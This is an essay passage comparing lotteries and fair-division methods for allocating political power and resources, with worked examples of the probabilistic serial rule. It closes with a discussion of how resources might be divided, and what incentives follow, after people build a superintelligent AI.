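With yearly draws, a faction that makes up 5 percent of the population has a 64 percent chance of ruling at least once in twenty years, and over 99 percent in a hundred years. The hundred-year calculation is the same as for a hundred districts, but the faction may have to wait years to rule. Individuals gain much less. In a world of eight billion people, someone who took part in eighty yearly draws would have a one in 100 million chance of ever ruling.

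Yearly draws also end as soon as one ruler refuses to leave and is able to stay. If 1 percent of those drawn would do this, the chance that the draws last a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Over a long enough period, repeated draws for complete control therefore select for a ruler who wants to keep power and is able to, just as a seizure of power does.

Short terms help only if the officeholder lacks the power to abolish them. This is a reason to spread power among many officials, some of whom can remove the others, rather than give all of it to a different person each year.

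### Fair chances of nearly fair shares

When a group is dividing resources, it can use a lottery to choose among divisions that are already fairly equal. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Aziz, Freeman and colleagues study goods that people cannot split, such as houses or paintings. They call a division envy-free if nobody would prefer another person's share. Giving everything to one person drawn at random is envy-free in expectation, since everyone has the same chance of winning, but after the draw all the losers envy the winner.

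Their method's results are also envy-free up to one good, meaning that the loser may envy the winner, but removing one item from the winner's share would end that envy. Their example has two people and four goods, presented here as Ana and Ben dividing four regions.

| | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Ben | 90 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Suppose each region is a cake, and Ana and Ben eat at the same speed, each always choosing their favourite of what is left. Both start with the north and eat half each. Ana then eats all of the east while Ben eats all of the south, and finally they share the west equally. The fraction of a region each person eats becomes their probability of getting it, so each has a 50 percent chance of getting the north and a 50 percent chance of getting the west, while Ana is certain to get the east and Ben the south.

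A single coin toss can produce these chances.

| | Ana gets | Worth to Ana | Ben gets | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | North and east | 85 | South and west | 7 |
| Tails | East and west | 30 | North and south | 95 |
| Average | | 57.5 | | 51 |

A toss for all four regions would be worth only 50 to each of them. When the toss instead leaves each of them with some regions, neither would prefer the other's prospects beforehand, since Ben's are worth 42.5 to Ana and Ana's are worth 49 to Ben. Afterwards, the loser envies the winner only because of the north. If the coin lands heads, for instance, Ben's regions are worth 7 to him, and Ana's would be worth 3 to him without the north.

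Aziz and colleagues prove that a lottery like this exists for any number of people and goods, if the value of a person's share is the sum of the values of the goods in it. The choice of lottery matters because lotteries that give people the same chances can produce different outcomes. If Ana and Ben rank two houses the same way, a coin toss can give each of them a 50 percent chance of each house, either by awarding both houses to the winner or by deciding who gets which house. Only the second method ensures that neither person gets everything.

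The method cannot always avoid waste. Suppose one painting is worth 7 to Ana and 4 to Ben, and each of three identical vases is worth 1 to Ana and 2 to Ben. If the lottery has to be envy-free for any values that fit their rankings, Ben must get the painting half of the time. When he does, Ana must get at least two vases, or removing the painting from Ben's share would not be enough to end her envy. But she would gain by giving Ben two vases for the painting, and he would be no worse off. Aziz and colleagues conclude that no lottery can satisfy both kinds of fairness here and avoid such waste. Ana and Ben could make the exchange themselves afterwards if trading is allowed.

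The eating method is the probabilistic serial rule, which gives a less unequal result than the draw but lacks its guarantee that no one can gain by lying. Suppose Ana ranks the regions north, east, south, west, while Ben ranks them east, south, north, west. If Ana is honest, she gets the north for certain and a half chance each of the south and the west. If she claims to like the east best, she and Ben each eat half of it first, and she still gets all of the north because Ben turns to the south next. She ends up with a half chance of the east instead of the south, which she prefers.

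For a group choosing who will control the future, the main weakness is that the standard guarantees fairness only "up to one good". Ben values the north at 90 out of 100, so if he loses it he is left with 7, even though the division meets the standard. If the one good is command of the armed forces, its owner can take all the others. The method also adds up the values of separate goods, which makes no sense when the goods give control only if one person holds them together. It suits land, money or distant galaxies, as long as someone else keeps the peace.

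The table compares the designs.

| Design | What the group draws | How often | What remains unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting ruler | One person | Once | The winner has all the power, and later people have no ticket |
| Lottery voting | One ballot per district | At every election | Majorities still win votes in the legislature |
| Athenian selection | Council members, jurors and minor officials | Repeatedly | People outside the pool never serve |
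| Single-issue legislatures | About 300 people per subject | A third of them each year | Members decide, and experts may steer them |
| Yearly ruler | One person | Every year | One person has all the power for the year and may keep it |
| Randomised fair division | One of several divisions of the goods | Once | One person may get the most valuable good |

### Dividing resources after advanced AI

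AI safety researchers have compared some other ways to divide resources if people build a superintelligent AI that does what they want. Many of these researchers would first ask the AI how to divide them. But how people expect resources to be divided could affect what they do beforehand, so the researchers also consider what behavior each rule would encourage.

If people get resources in proportion to what they already control, they have a reason to grab as much control of AI as possible, even if that means doing less to make it safe. If everyone alive gets an equal share, they have a reason to spread their ideals and to have many children who share them. The AI could instead use the resources to do the most good, with no preference for people who already exist. This avoids both problems but gives people no reward for helping, and many would resist a plan that might replace them with happier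 beings.

Another option is to reward people for the good they did before. This seems to create the best incentives, though past benefactors may not use their wealth well. It could also encourage people to take dangerous risks to win the reward. Suppose someone can take charge of a dangerous project, with a 10 percent chance of saving the world, or leave it to a rival who has a 15 percent chance. If only the person who saves the world gets the reward, an ambitious person will take charge, even though this makes it more likely that everyone dies.

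A uniform draw creates almost the same incentives as equal shares, since everyone has the same expected share. People would gain nothing by grabbing control of AI first, as long as they were sure the draw would happen. But they would still want as many like-minded people as possible to hold tickets. The draw therefore offers no better incentives than equal shares, and it gives one person everything.

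Some researchers instead think it should not matter who is in charge. A small group may have to use powerful AI to prevent a catastrophe, because no competent worldwide body exists to do it. The group should then pass the larger questions about the future to a process that leaves room for moral progress. If the Romans had made their values permanent, it would have been a tragedy, and the same may be true of ours. On this view, even a worldwide vote would be a mistake if it settled everything at once.

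The view that the winner would hand over power also weakens the case for a draw. If every possible winner would do so, the group could pick anyone and would not need to draw lots. If only 60 percent of people would, the draw has a 40 percent chance of producing a permanent ruler. Those who hold this view hope that the people who gain control will be better than average, because anyone careful enough to make a superintelligent AI safe is likely to see why they should not rule with it. That would be a reason to leave those people in charge instead of drawing a name.

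The hope may be justified for some of them. But it conflicts with the evidence that seizing power favours people who want it, and nobody else can tell someone who means to give up control from someone who only promises to. The others would be safer if they could make the handover binding before anyone had control. It would then matter much less whether they had chosen the person by lot.

The process that takes over would also need some fixed limits. If everything remained open, somebody might later create beings in order to torture them. Ruling that out for good means making at least one permanent decision for people who have not been born, though very few of them would want to reverse it.
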